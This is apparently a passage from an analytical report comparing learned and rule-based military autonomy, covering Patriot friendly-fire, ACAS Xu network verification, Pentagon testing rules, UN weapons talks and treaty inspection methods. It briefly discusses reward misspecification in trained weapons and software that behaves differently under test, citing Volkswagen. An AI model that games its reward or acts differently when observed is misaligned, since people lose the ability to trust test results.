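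The second condition depended on working equipment in both the aircraft and the battery. The inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit didn't display. The battery could send encrypted queries, but its crew had not loaded the codes for a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, which left the crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace and may have contributed to the codes not being loaded.

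The classification rule worked as people had written it. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they had trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Caplin (2004), announcing the findings to Parliament as a defence minister, listed the "wide classification criteria" as one of several contributory factors.

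In the same campaign, a Patriot battery also shot down an American F/A-18, killing its pilot. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that the system misclassified one of the two aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Board still judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended.

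Patriot's error rate depends on whether its two mistakes are compared with its engagements or with all friendly flights. Friendly aircraft made up 18 percent of its engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, which fits two out of eleven. But the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. Because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, a classifier that wrongly flagged only one sortie in 10,000 would still produce about four false targets along with the nine real ones, whether a programmer wrote it or a network learned it.

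### How learned policies fail

Learned policies share these problems and add some of their own, beginning with distribution shift. Suppose a network recognizes vehicles correctly 98 percent of the time on dry ground and 70 percent of the time in snow. (The figures are invented.) If 5 percent of the test pictures show snow, its overall score is

0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 70 = 96.6 percent

In a winter campaign where 80 percent of the scenes are snowy, the same network scores 75.6 percent, even though the software is identical and the test report was accurate. A tester who had thought of snow could have caught the problem, but a network may also depend on something nobody thought to vary, such as the angle of the sun or the make of the camera.

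Deliberate deception makes the average score even less useful, because an opponent chooses the conditions. A mistake that occurs once in a million ordinary encounters can occur almost every time if the enemy knows how to cause it, as KataGo's did against its trained adversary. A decoy that transmits on the right frequency will also fool a rule-based drone that looks up radars in a table, but the drone's makers can predict from the table which decoys will work, while the makers of a network have to search for them.

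With reinforcement learning, the reward may also fail to capture what the designers wanted. In a harmless case, Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent retreated at close range, probably because of its training setup. A weapon rewarded for destroying targets, with too little penalty for harming nearby civilians, could do much more damage, and its policy might still look excellent in every scenario the designers had scored.

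Researchers can now prove some things about how networks respond to altered images, but only on a small scale. One task in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) connects a classifier for handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection, to a second network that generates realistic variations of the digits. The verification tool has to certify that the classifier labels every variation in a given set correctly. A tank under a camouflage net is a harder subject, and no one has a complete description of how it can look.

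### What a test can promise

A state machine with 12 modes has 12 × 11 = 132 possible transitions between different modes. Testers can list them all and check which ones the design permits. If a policy responds to ten sensed quantities, dividing the range of each into ten bands gives 10¹⁰, or 10 billion, combinations. At one simulated trial a second, testing each combination once would take about 317 years. A thousand computers could finish in four months, but they would have tried only one point in each combination.

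The comparison is unfair to learned policies, because a state machine also has to sense the world before it changes modes. If its conditions involve ten continuous quantities, its input space is just as large. Its advantage is that testers can read its code. If each quantity matters only through a single cutoff, the code behaves uniformly within each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 regions, and testers can try each region and then both sides of each cutoff. They lose much of this advantage when the code has thousands of interacting conditions, and all of it when they don't have the code.

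Where nobody can list the cases, testers fall back on statistics. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1 percent and n = 300, this is about 4.9 percent. So if 300 trials produce no failures, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The bound is roughly 3/n, which makes rare failures very expensive to rule out:

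| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 61,500 | 1 in 20,500 (Patriot's rate of shootdowns per friendly sortie in 2003) |

A test of 300 random sorties from the 2003 campaign would have had a 98.5 percent chance of passing without a friendly shootdown.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the trials, so three hundred successes in a desert are weak evidence of reliability in a forest. If the system follows a written rule, testers may be able to extend the result to new conditions. When the rule uses only distance and angle, for example, they can confirm from the code that trees matter only if they affect those two measurements. Testers cannot confirm this for a network that takes in a whole camera image, because any pixel may affect the result.

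More trials would help, and uncrewed aircraft may make them easier to run. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends that the Pentagon's test safety policies account for the different risk to life when no crew is aboard. It also cautions that technical measures may not reflect performance in operations. A force could lose a battle even if its image recognizer labeled 99 percent of pictures correctly, if the other 1 percent were all the enemy's command vehicles.

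### ACAS X, one policy in two forms

Aircraft collision avoidance is the clearest comparison because engineers have built the same policy as a table and as a neural network. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of an approaching aircraft and recommend a maneuver. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, can tell the aircraft to turn gently or sharply to the left or right, or report "clear of conflict".

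Engineers produced the original policy by dynamic programming, an optimization method. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the result as a table of scores. Seven quantities describe an encounter, including the distance to the intruder, the speeds of both aircraft and the previous advisory. For each of 120 million combinations of these quantities, the table holds a score for each of the five possible advisories, or 600 million scores in total. The system looks up the combination nearest to the current encounter and gives the advisory with the highest score.

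The full table took hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned it by a factor of 180, it needed more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores. It had about 600,000 parameters and fit into 2.4 megabytes.

The network chose a different advisory from the table in 2.02 percent of the listed states, which is about 2.4 million of them. That sounds alarming, but in 1.5 million simulated encounters the network did slightly better:

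| | Table | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Over 2 gigabytes | 2.4 megabytes |
| Near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| Share of encounters with an alert | 55.5 percent | 53.1 percent |
| Computing time | 1× | 50× |

Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's scores changing smoothly between the listed states, while the table jumps from one entry to the next. The network was therefore not always wrong when it disagreed with the table, but nobody could tell which disagreements were harmless from their number alone.

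To recover the lost speed, the researchers replaced the network with 45 smaller ones. The first set of small networks had 25 percent more near collisions than the updated table they were using by then, and they needed two repairs to eliminate the difference.

Designers had put a penalty into the table to discourage the system from announcing "clear of conflict" while the aircraft were still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty created a sharp jump in the scores, which the networks blurred. As one repair, the researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had ordinary code add it back to the networks' output. The finished system therefore included a hand-written adjustment because the networks had learned it badly.

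The other repair is more instructive for anyone maintaining such a system. Designers tune ACAS Xu by adding small penalties to the scores while it runs. In an invented example, the table scores "clear of conflict" at −5.0 and a strong left turn at −5.4, so a penalty of 0.5 on the first changes the advice to the turn. Training had encouraged the networks to overestimate the best option and underestimate the rest, so a network might score the same options at −4.7 and −5.9. It would start with the same advice as the table, but adding the penalty would not change its advice. Julian and colleagues fixed this by including the penalties when calculating the correct answers for training. The final networks had 1.45 near collisions per 10,000 encounters and the updated table had 1.47, effectively a tie, but the networks reversed their advice slightly more often.

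Julian and colleagues acknowledged that simulations could not guarantee what the networks would do in every state, and they pointed to *formal verification*, which uses mathematical proof instead of samples. A program called Reluplex made this possible for small networks. Each element in the middle layers of these networks computes max(0, x), so it is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs x. Once the program treats each element as on or off, the network reduces to a set of linear equations. Reluplex searches for any input that would break a stated property, such as "always alert when an intruder is nearby". If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the range.

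The number of cases makes this difficult. The networks used as a standard test have 300 such elements, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many can't occur, and a good program rules out huge groups of them at once, but the work still grows very quickly with the size of the network. Researchers originally checked ten properties. Their runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition repeats these checks with four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. It allows 116 seconds for each so that they all fit into six hours.

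Networks do not always satisfy every required property, so some researchers now study how often a network violates one. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that an ACAS Xu network will choose "clear of conflict" where one of the ten properties forbids it. These bounds are more informative than a finding that the property does not always hold, but, like the results of a statistical test, they depend on the assumed mix of encounters.

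Even a proved property may concern only a single decision. Avoiding a collision takes many decisions in a row, and each turn changes the situation for the next one. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined the whole sequence by working backward from dangerous states and found that the compressed system was unsafe. In one sample encounter, the networks command a gentle right turn second after second while an intruding aircraft closes from about 4,200 feet to 2,300. They then command a sharp right turn, but the distance keeps shrinking. The finding applies to an early prototype, not the ACAS X that regulators later standardized.

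A newer approach keeps part of the table. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks for two simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They compared the networks with the original tables at every listed state. Wherever a network was wrong, they stored the right answer in a small extra table, which the system checks first. The networks were right in 99.65 percent of states for turns and 97.77 percent for climbs and descents, so the extra tables needed roughly 7,500 and 810,000 entries. The combined systems took up 4.8 and 223 megabytes.

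This guarantees that the system gives the same advice as the table at every state the table lists. Between those states, the system rounds to the nearest one, and Christensen and colleagues leave a guarantee covering the continuous space to later work. An earlier version of the method did cover continuous regions, but only at fixed speeds and a single setting of the time variable. The guarantee also can't make the system safer than the table. Engineers calculated the table from a model of how aircraft behave, and it still allowed near collisions in simulation.

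ACAS X was an unusually favorable case because the researchers had a complete table of correct answers before training. No such table exists for a target recognizer, since even a grayscale image 64 pixels square, with 256 shades, has 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions, a number with almost 10,000 digits. A dogfighting agent has a manageable number of inputs but no agreed best move for every situation. In both cases, engineers can still prove limited properties or constrain the network with written limits, as they did on the X-62A.

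### What regulators and the Pentagon ask for

Civil regulators have not settled how to certify learned software for the most critical jobs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning in 2024. Christensen and colleagues report that it adds steps for checking the training process to the usual development cycle, and that EASA asks developers for evidence that a model behaves stably across all the conditions it is meant for. EASA also asks them to quantify how well the model will handle new data, but concedes that the known mathematical bounds are typically too loose to help with large networks. A proposed third issue, which extends the guidance from machine learning to AI in general, was still out for consultation when Christensen and colleagues wrote.

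So far, developers have shown that some learned functions, including software that reads runway signs, can satisfy conventional aviation processes up to the middle of the five criticality levels. A collision-avoidance system that could turn an aircraft toward an intruder needs more assurance than that, which is why Christensen and colleagues checked every listed state.

The Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational testing, which covers realistic trials before and after a system enters service, addresses distribution shift. It requires testers to keep a set of test data that developers never see and that shares no examples with the training data. The set must include both familiar and unfamiliar cases. Tests of survivability and lethality must include attempts to evade the model and to poison its data. Once the system is in service, testers must support monitoring, detect changes in the incoming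 data early, and allow for a return to an earlier version if something goes wrong.

Some of these requirements would make little sense for hand-written rules. For instance, the manual requires testers to allow for the possibility that repeated training on the same data will produce different models. Compiling the same hand-written code twice should not change what it does, although two programmers would write different code from the same specification.

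However, the manual states that it does not apply to reinforcement learning, and that officials will update it when test procedures for such methods mature. It focuses on supervised learning, so it would cover most target recognizers but not a policy like Lockheed Martin's from AlphaDogfight. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) supports testing while engineers are still building a system, but it is guidance and can't fill this gap in the operational manual. An official who hears that a fighter's tactics are "learned" should therefore ask by which method, because the answer determines whether the manual applies.

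Political pressure could shorten these tests. The June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update of the autonomy directive and also aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026). Gallego wrote to the Pentagon that shortening test schedules could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths in allied countries. Congress is considering some protection. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the defense bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with lawmakers.

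### Do speed and supervision matter more?

A skeptic could reasonably object that this focus on learning is misplaced. Nothing in the published findings on the Patriot shootdowns involves a trained model. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot operated largely automatically, a design suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the conditions in Iraq, and it recommended more operator involvement and control. Those criticisms would fit any fast, highly automated weapon. On this view, anyone estimating how much harm a weapon may do should look at its complexity, its speed and whether a person can stop it in time.

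A rough formula supports the skeptic:

expected wrongful attacks = encounters × chance of a wrong decision × chance that nobody stops it

Suppose a weapon meets 10,000 friendly or civilian objects and wrongly decides to attack one in 1,000, or ten in total. If operators catch nine of those errors, one wrongful attack remains. If they catch only one, because they have seconds to act or have come to trust the machine, nine remain. Whether the software is scripted, rule-based or learned doesn't directly enter this calculation.

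A system that is supervised on paper may not achieve the better figure in practice. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied. People also misidentify friendly forces without an automatic classifier to mislead them. In the same campaign, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

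Calculating risk requires an estimate of the chance of a wrong decision, and whether a system's behavior is learned affects how well anyone can know that chance. After 300 trials without a wrong decision, the 95 percent upper confidence bound is about 1 percent, which would allow 100 wrong decisions in 10,000 encounters. Engineers can narrow that range by examining the code if the rules are short and readable, but for a trained network they usually need more trials, and the results may no longer apply when the weather, the enemy or the model changes.

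Learning can also weaken supervision. An officer could have warned a Patriot crew that the computer might misclassify a descending aircraft with a failed IFF transponder as an anti-radiation missile, so the crew would have known when to be suspicious. Such a warning is much harder to write for a neural network, because its developers may not know which inputs it will misclassify. The Pentagon's manual seems to address this problem, since it calls for testers to assess how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, including when the system is outside the conditions it was designed for.

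The skeptic has the better case when the task is to rank weapons by the harm they could do. The most important question about an unfamiliar weapon is whether a person can stop a wrong attack in time, not whether its software was trained. But the reply is right about the evidence behind a safety claim. Passing 300 tests is weaker evidence for a neural network that processes camera images in a new climate than for a short rule whose inputs haven't changed. Still, learned functions aren't always riskier. Researchers have proved properties of the small ACAS Xu networks that would be very hard to prove for a large, complicated set of hand-written rules.

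### Misjudging a rival's system

A military that faces a rival's drone usually has to plan without seeing its code, and it can mistake learned behavior for a written rule or the reverse. Suppose the drone has turned away every time two fighters approached together. If planners think it is following a written rule, they may send pairs of fighters and expect the drone to keep turning away. But a trained policy might have been responding to something else about the pairs, such as their speed or altitude, and could attack the first pair that flies differently. A written rule could also contain a condition the planners had not seen, but after enough varied encounters they would have a better chance of guessing it than of guessing what a trained policy responds to.

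The opposite mistake, taking a rule-based weapon for a learned one, wastes effort. Planners who believe that a simple radar-hunting drone runs a neural network may spend months designing patterns to confuse a camera it doesn't have, when a cheap transmitter would have fooled it. They may also assume the rival's software adapts during a battle, and rush their own learned weapons into service to keep up. If they shorten testing to do so, they put their own troops at greater risk to match a capability the rival doesn't have.

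Uncertainty itself can decide the best plan. Suppose one countermeasure works 80 percent of the time against a rule-based drone and 20 percent against a learned one, while a more general one, such as moving the target under cover, works 55 percent of the time against either. (These figures are invented too.) If q is the probability that the drone is rule-based, the specialized countermeasure succeeds with probability

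0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

It is better only if q is above about 58 percent. An observer who started at even odds and then saw the maker's best clip out of 20 would put q at around 47 percent, and so should choose the general one. Better intelligence about the software would be worth paying for only if it could move q past the threshold.

Misjudgment is most dangerous in a crisis. If a rival's drone sinks a patrol boat, leaders who think the drone follows written rules may conclude that somebody ordered the attack and retaliate for an accident. If they think it runs a learned policy, they may excuse an attack that a commander ordered, and the rival has a strong reason to encourage them by blaming the software. Knowing how the software was made wouldn't establish intent in either case. The Tornado's crew, for example, died because of a hand-written rule that nobody had meant to apply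 to them.

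## Could inspectors verify a treaty limit that depends on learning?

An agreement that inspectors check could spare states some of the guesswork about each other's weapons. The rules under discussion at the United Nations mostly concern what a weapon does and who controls it, so they would apply whether the weapon uses a trained network or a list of written rules. A limit on learning itself would be much harder to verify than a limit on missiles, because a technician can replace a drone's software in minutes without changing anything on the outside.

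### Do any proposed rules depend on learning?

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular kinds of weapons. From 2024 to 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or GGE on LAWS, spent 30 days of formal meetings drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. (The chair had proposed stopping the clock that afternoon. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts the actual end in the early hours of September 5.)

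GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of December 18, 2025, has a definition that covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Like the Pentagon's definition, it depends on who chooses the target. The central words in paragraph 25 of the adopted report are "is capable of". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair said for the record before the report was adopted that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a weapon's purpose. A promise to use a weapon only under supervision would therefore not obviously exempt it from the text, whereas the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category depends partly on intended use.

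The December draft mentions machine learning once, in a recommendation that states prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". These parameters presumably include the target types, area and duration that the draft also recommends limiting.

Suppose a commander authorizes a drone to attack tanks in an area of 20 square kilometers for 30 minutes. The drone would break the rule if it learned during the mission to attack trucks as well, or if it had a hand-written instruction to double the search area whenever it found nothing. A drone that recognized tanks with a frozen network and stayed within the limits would comply. So would one whose tracker adjusted to a single tank's appearance during the final dive, although that is online learning in a narrow sense. The word "including" in the rule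 makes learning one example of a forbidden change, so deleting the reference to learning would alter the rule very little.

Paragraph 36(d) of the adopted report covers the same subject. Turkey told the meeting that it read the paragraph as allowing autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had authorized beforehand. On that reading, frozen policies and online learning are both acceptable as long as the system stays within those parameters.

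Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers disliked the word "significantly" when the chair consulted them in January 2026. A drone that widened its search from 20 square kilometers to 21 might pass and one that widened it to 40 probably wouldn't, but the draft sets no threshold.

One delegation at the same consultation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems. Such a ban would cover some frozen policies, including networks that fail in conditions nobody thought to test. It would also cover systems of hand-written rules whose interactions nobody understood, but it might allow a small network whose important properties engineers had proved. The December draft contains a narrower version, which prohibits using a weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as the laws of war require.

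Delegations debated wording that came closer to the difference between written and learned software. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the final session, Mexico and Peru support a requirement that weapons be predictable, explainable and traceable. Australia and Singapore want "adequately" or "sufficiently" before such words. The United Kingdom points out that traceability usually means being able to reconstruct a system's "data lineage, and decision logic", and suggests referring only to explainability.

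A traceability requirement would have applied to frozen policies. The developer of a trained network would have needed records of the examples it learned from, while the developer of a short rule could have pointed to the rule and whoever wrote it. But Human Rights Watch says the final version removed predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability at the insistence of certain states, including Russia and the United States. That version also removed references to design and development, the stages when most training happens.

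| Wording | Status | Would it catch a frozen policy? | Would it catch online learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is capable of" selecting and engaging targets without an operator | Adopted | Only if it chooses targets | Only if it chooses targets |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | In the December draft; paragraph 36(d) covers the subject | Only if it changes them | Only if it changes them |
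| Effects that people can't anticipate and limit | In the December draft | If that is true of the planned use | More easily, because the policy may differ from the one that testers saw |
| Traceable data and decision logic | Removed | Yes | Yes |

### Two more years of talks

The expert group's report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026. Decisions there require consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Governments will not decide whether it should be binding until after the drafting.

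Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed immediate negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons. About 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Russia argued that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It also objected to the agenda, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers such as the European Union, so delegates negotiated informally.

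*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who said that the UK, South Korea, Japan and Turkey also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. China's position was compatible with almost any outcome. It had told a preparatory meeting in September that it supported further rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a mutually acceptable mandate, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

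The conference's Swiss president called the compromise a significant step forward, and the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained of a "watered-down mandate". Before the conference, the coalition had asked for a binding agreement within a year and a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

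Campaigners' counts of supporters vary because they measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts support for a binding instrument in general at 130 countries. By September, 76 had backed a move to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention. In November the coalition counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

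The figure of 70 matters because the convention has a route around the consensus rule. According to the coalition, Article 8 lets a majority of the parties, at least 65, call a negotiating conference after a state makes a written proposal. Some states that support talks might not agree to hold them over Russian and American objections, and any resulting protocol would not bind countries that refused to join.

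Inspections barely figured in the negotiations. Jurist, Reuters and the Associated Press describe arguments over legal form and procedure, but no proposal for inspectors. The December draft relies on each state to review its own weapons and investigate its own incidents, and states could voluntarily exchange practices for the legal reviews. Ukraine argued in the September session that the duty to investigate "does not lie exclusively within the internal jurisdiction of the state", according to the United Nations transcript. Turkey, by contrast, asked the meeting to record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, which an inspector checking a limit on learning would probably ask for first.

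The draft also applies rules for physical weapons that don't suit software. It would let states keep prohibited weapons for training and for developing countermeasures, but only in the minimum quantity necessary, and would require states to destroy the weapons afterwards. Acheson reports that the chair took this language from the treaty on cluster munitions, and that one participant complained that he had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency obligations. An inspector can count cluster bombs and watch a crew destroy them, but the minimum quantity of a trained model is one file, which anyone can copy, so watching someone delete it doesn't show whether copies remain.

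### Declarations and demonstrations

This section uses two hypothetical limits that go beyond the Geneva text to examine what inspectors could do. A *ban on learned targeting* would forbid weapons from choosing targets with a trained model. A *ban on online learning* would allow trained models but forbid them from changing once the weapon is activated.

The simplest first step is for each state to declare its weapons and, for each function, whether people wrote, trained or computed the behavior. A declaration doesn't show that the entry is true, but later evidence can contradict it. If a state declared that a drone uses only written rules and someone recovered one with a trained recognizer in its memory, the find would contradict the state's own declaration.

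Declarations would need careful wording. A company that installed only a decision tree extracted from a trained network could truthfully declare "if-then rules". Tables that engineers computed by optimization would need their own category, or states would list them under whichever one suited them.

Purchasing records could help inspectors check a declaration. In March 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held an event in Geneva on responsible military procurement. The event note, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the phase when officials carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. The event was not about inspections, but the same documents would interest an inspector. For example, a contract for a million labeled pictures of vehicles would be hard to reconcile with a declaration that the targeting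 rules were written by hand.

A demonstration lets inspectors watch the weapon operate. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has compiled realistic scenarios for discussing how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and inspectors could stage similar ones with decoys. They could check whether a drone stays inside its area, stops when an operator orders it to and ignores a decoy ambulance. They could not tell from watching the drone whether its behavior was learned, for the same reasons that an outside observer can't, though they would have the advantage of choosing the tests.

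The behavior inspectors see in a demonstration might occur only there. A program could switch to a cautious set of rules whenever satellite navigation placed it at the test range. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them.

### Reading code and model files

Inspectors could establish much more with access to the software. An experienced engineer would quickly recognize a trained network by its large file of parameters, and could trace its output to see whether the network selects a target, steers the drone or only draws a box on the operator's screen.

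Inspectors could find a neural network in a program more easily than they could prove that nothing in the program was learned. Suppose it contains the line "attack if the signal is above 0.62". An engineer might have chosen 0.62 after a week of tests, or a training program might have set it. The line would be the same either way, so inspectors would need the development history. A log in which the figure moves from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.62 over several months, with a named engineer explaining each change, would be fairly convincing, but a state with enough time could fabricate one afterwards.

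A treaty that required records of training would be easier to verify than one that prohibited training. To prove where a trained model came from, a state can save the network's parameters at intervals and give inspectors two consecutive versions with the data used between them. Inspectors then repeat that stretch of training and check that it turns the earlier version into the later one. They would have to allow for the small differences between graphics processors that Lockheed Martin's engineers encountered.

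Inspectors could also use the code to help enforce the ban on online learning, by looking for any instruction that changes the parameters after launch. They could then record the parameters before a test flight and compare them after landing. If the two sets match, the drone probably learned nothing that lasted. It might still have adapted temporarily, as some trackers do, in working memory that it lost when the power went off, so the treaty would need to specify whether that counts as learning.

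Few militaries would willingly hand over this material. The code for a target recognizer would show an opponent what the drone looks for, and a copy of the model would let the opponent test decoys until one worked. Inspectors could instead examine everything in a guarded room, on the inspected state's computers, and leave with only an agreed answer such as "no trained model found". That would protect the secrets fairly well, but other governments would have to trust the inspectors, and the inspectors would have to trust the inspected state's computers.

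### Matching the inspected program to the installed one

After approving a program, inspectors must still confirm that it is the one on the drone. The usual tool is a *hash function*, which turns a file of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, and changing a single character in the file changes about half of them. Inspectors compute the codes for the approved file and the file on the drone, then check that they match. The chance that two different files match by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

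The comparison is only as good as the equipment that does it. If the drone computes its own code, someone could have programmed it to store the right answer and repeat it. Inspectors can block this trick by choosing a fresh random number r on the day and requiring

H(r, f)

where f is the installed file and H is the hash function. Nobody could have prepared the answer in advance, because nobody knew r. But a rigged drone could keep a spare copy of the approved file, compute the answer from that and fly with another program.

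To prevent this, inspectors could fill all the unused storage with random data and include that data in the calculation, which leaves no room for a second program. In an invented but ordinary case, filling 64 gigabytes of storage at 100 megabytes a second would take about 11 minutes. The drone could also contain an undeclared memory chip, so a careful team would open the casing, photograph the circuit boards and read the chips with its own equipment.

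Some processors have a protected component that measures the software at startup and signs the result with a secret key. This could let inspectors check a weapon's software remotely every time it starts. But they would have to trust the component's manufacturer and whoever loaded the key. A state is unlikely to accept a rival's chip in its weapons, or to believe the results from a chip that the rival made for its own.

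### Protected records of each engagement

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann proposed that states keep protected records of each engagement. A record could include the time, the last camera images, the operator's commands and the hash of the software in use. The state would keep the records secret unless someone challenged an attack.

One way to protect them is to link them in a chain. After engagement number i, the state computes

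hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, Lᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the new record and hᵢ₋₁ is the code from the previous one. It deposits only the short code hᵢ with an international body, which learns nothing about the attack from it. Suppose the state has deposited 300 codes when a dispute arises over engagement 140. It hands over that record, and the body recomputes the code. If someone had altered the record after the attack, code 140 would no longer match, and neither would any of the 160 codes that follow.

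Engagement records give investigators the most information about responsibility of these methods. They can show whether an operator approved the target, and the software hash links the attack to a version that inspectors may already have examined. If that version contained a trained recognizer, the record could also include the recognizer's score for the target.

But the chain protects a record only after the state deposits the record's code. A record that was false from the start will pass every later check, and the chain can't reveal an attack that nobody recorded. Other countries would have to learn of such an attack some other way, such as from wreckage, and then ask for its record.

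### Finding the training

Inspectors could look for training instead of for trained weapons. This approach is more promising for the largest AI models, which need data centers full of specialized chips, than for the networks inside drones. Suppose a small image recognizer needs 50 billion operations for each picture during training, and its developer runs through 100,000 pictures 100 times. The total is

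50 × 10⁹ × 100,000 × 100 = 5 × 10¹⁷ operations

A single graphics card that manages 20 trillion operations a second would finish the job in about seven hours. These figures are rough assumptions, but even if the job needed a hundred times as much computation, ten such cards, which would fit in an ordinary office, could finish it in about three days.

Training can also happen near the front. Kronshtadt's Mushtra-E, for instance, retrains recognition networks on a military unit's own footage. To cover every place where such training is possible, inspectors would have to visit universities, video game studios and many private homes.

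Inspectors could still learn something about larger projects from their facilities. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting networks took up to a month to train, and such a program also needs simulators and pilots to review the fights. Inspectors who found these would know that someone was training air combat agents, but not whether the agents were installed in an aircraft.

### A drone that passes at three and changes at five past

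An invented example shows what a thorough inspection would achieve. A state has 200 attack drones and has accepted a ban on learned targeting. It declares that the drones recognize radar vehicles by comparing the vehicles' signals with a written table. Each drone also carries a navigation camera and a small processor that could easily run a trained image recognizer.

At 10:00 the inspectors choose a drone at random and take control of it. They compile the source code and read it, finding the table and a set of written conditions but no trained model. They remove the drone's storage, read it with their own equipment and confirm that its hash matches that of the code they compiled. In the afternoon they watch the drone attack two decoy transmitters and ignore a third that isn't in the table. At 15:00 they sign a report and return the drone.

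At 15:05 a technician connects a cable to the drone and copies a 15-megabyte file containing a trained recognizer, along with a program that uses it. At 10 megabytes a second, copying the recognizer takes 1.5 seconds. Restarting and checking the drone takes a few minutes. By 15:15 the drone can choose targets with a learned model, and it looks the same as it did in the morning.

The inspectors' report is still accurate. They verified that one drone contained only written targeting software during the five hours they controlled it, but they did not verify anything about that drone after 15:00 or about the other 199. They also learned that the state has a working rule-based version. This is some evidence that the rest of the fleet uses it, since a state that intended to cheat might not have built one, although it might also have built one just for the inspectors.

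Checking more drones helps only if the visit is a surprise. If 20 of the 200 carry trained models and inspectors pick ten at random, they have about a 66 percent chance of finding at least one. But if erasing a model takes five minutes, ten technicians could erase all 20 in ten minutes, while the inspectors were still going through entry checks at the gate.

To make an inspection's result last longer, inspectors might seal the drone's data port, although many drones can also receive updates by radio. A lock that accepts new software only if both the state and the inspectors have signed it would be stronger. The drone would then stay as inspected for as long as the lock held and nobody replaced the processor. But it is hard to imagine a government at war agreeing to seek foreign inspectors' permission to update its own drones against a new type of jamming.

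The example also shows that "is capable of" is ambiguous. The drone already chooses its own radar targets, so it falls under the Geneva definition both morning and evening. But if the morning's software had required an operator to pick each target, the drone's status that morning would depend on what counts as capability. If only the installed software counts, an update could bring the drone under the definition or take it out. If any software the hardware could run counts, the definition would cover nearly every armed drone with a camera and a reasonably powerful processor. The chair's statement on capability doesn't settle which reading is right.

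### Why missiles are easier to count

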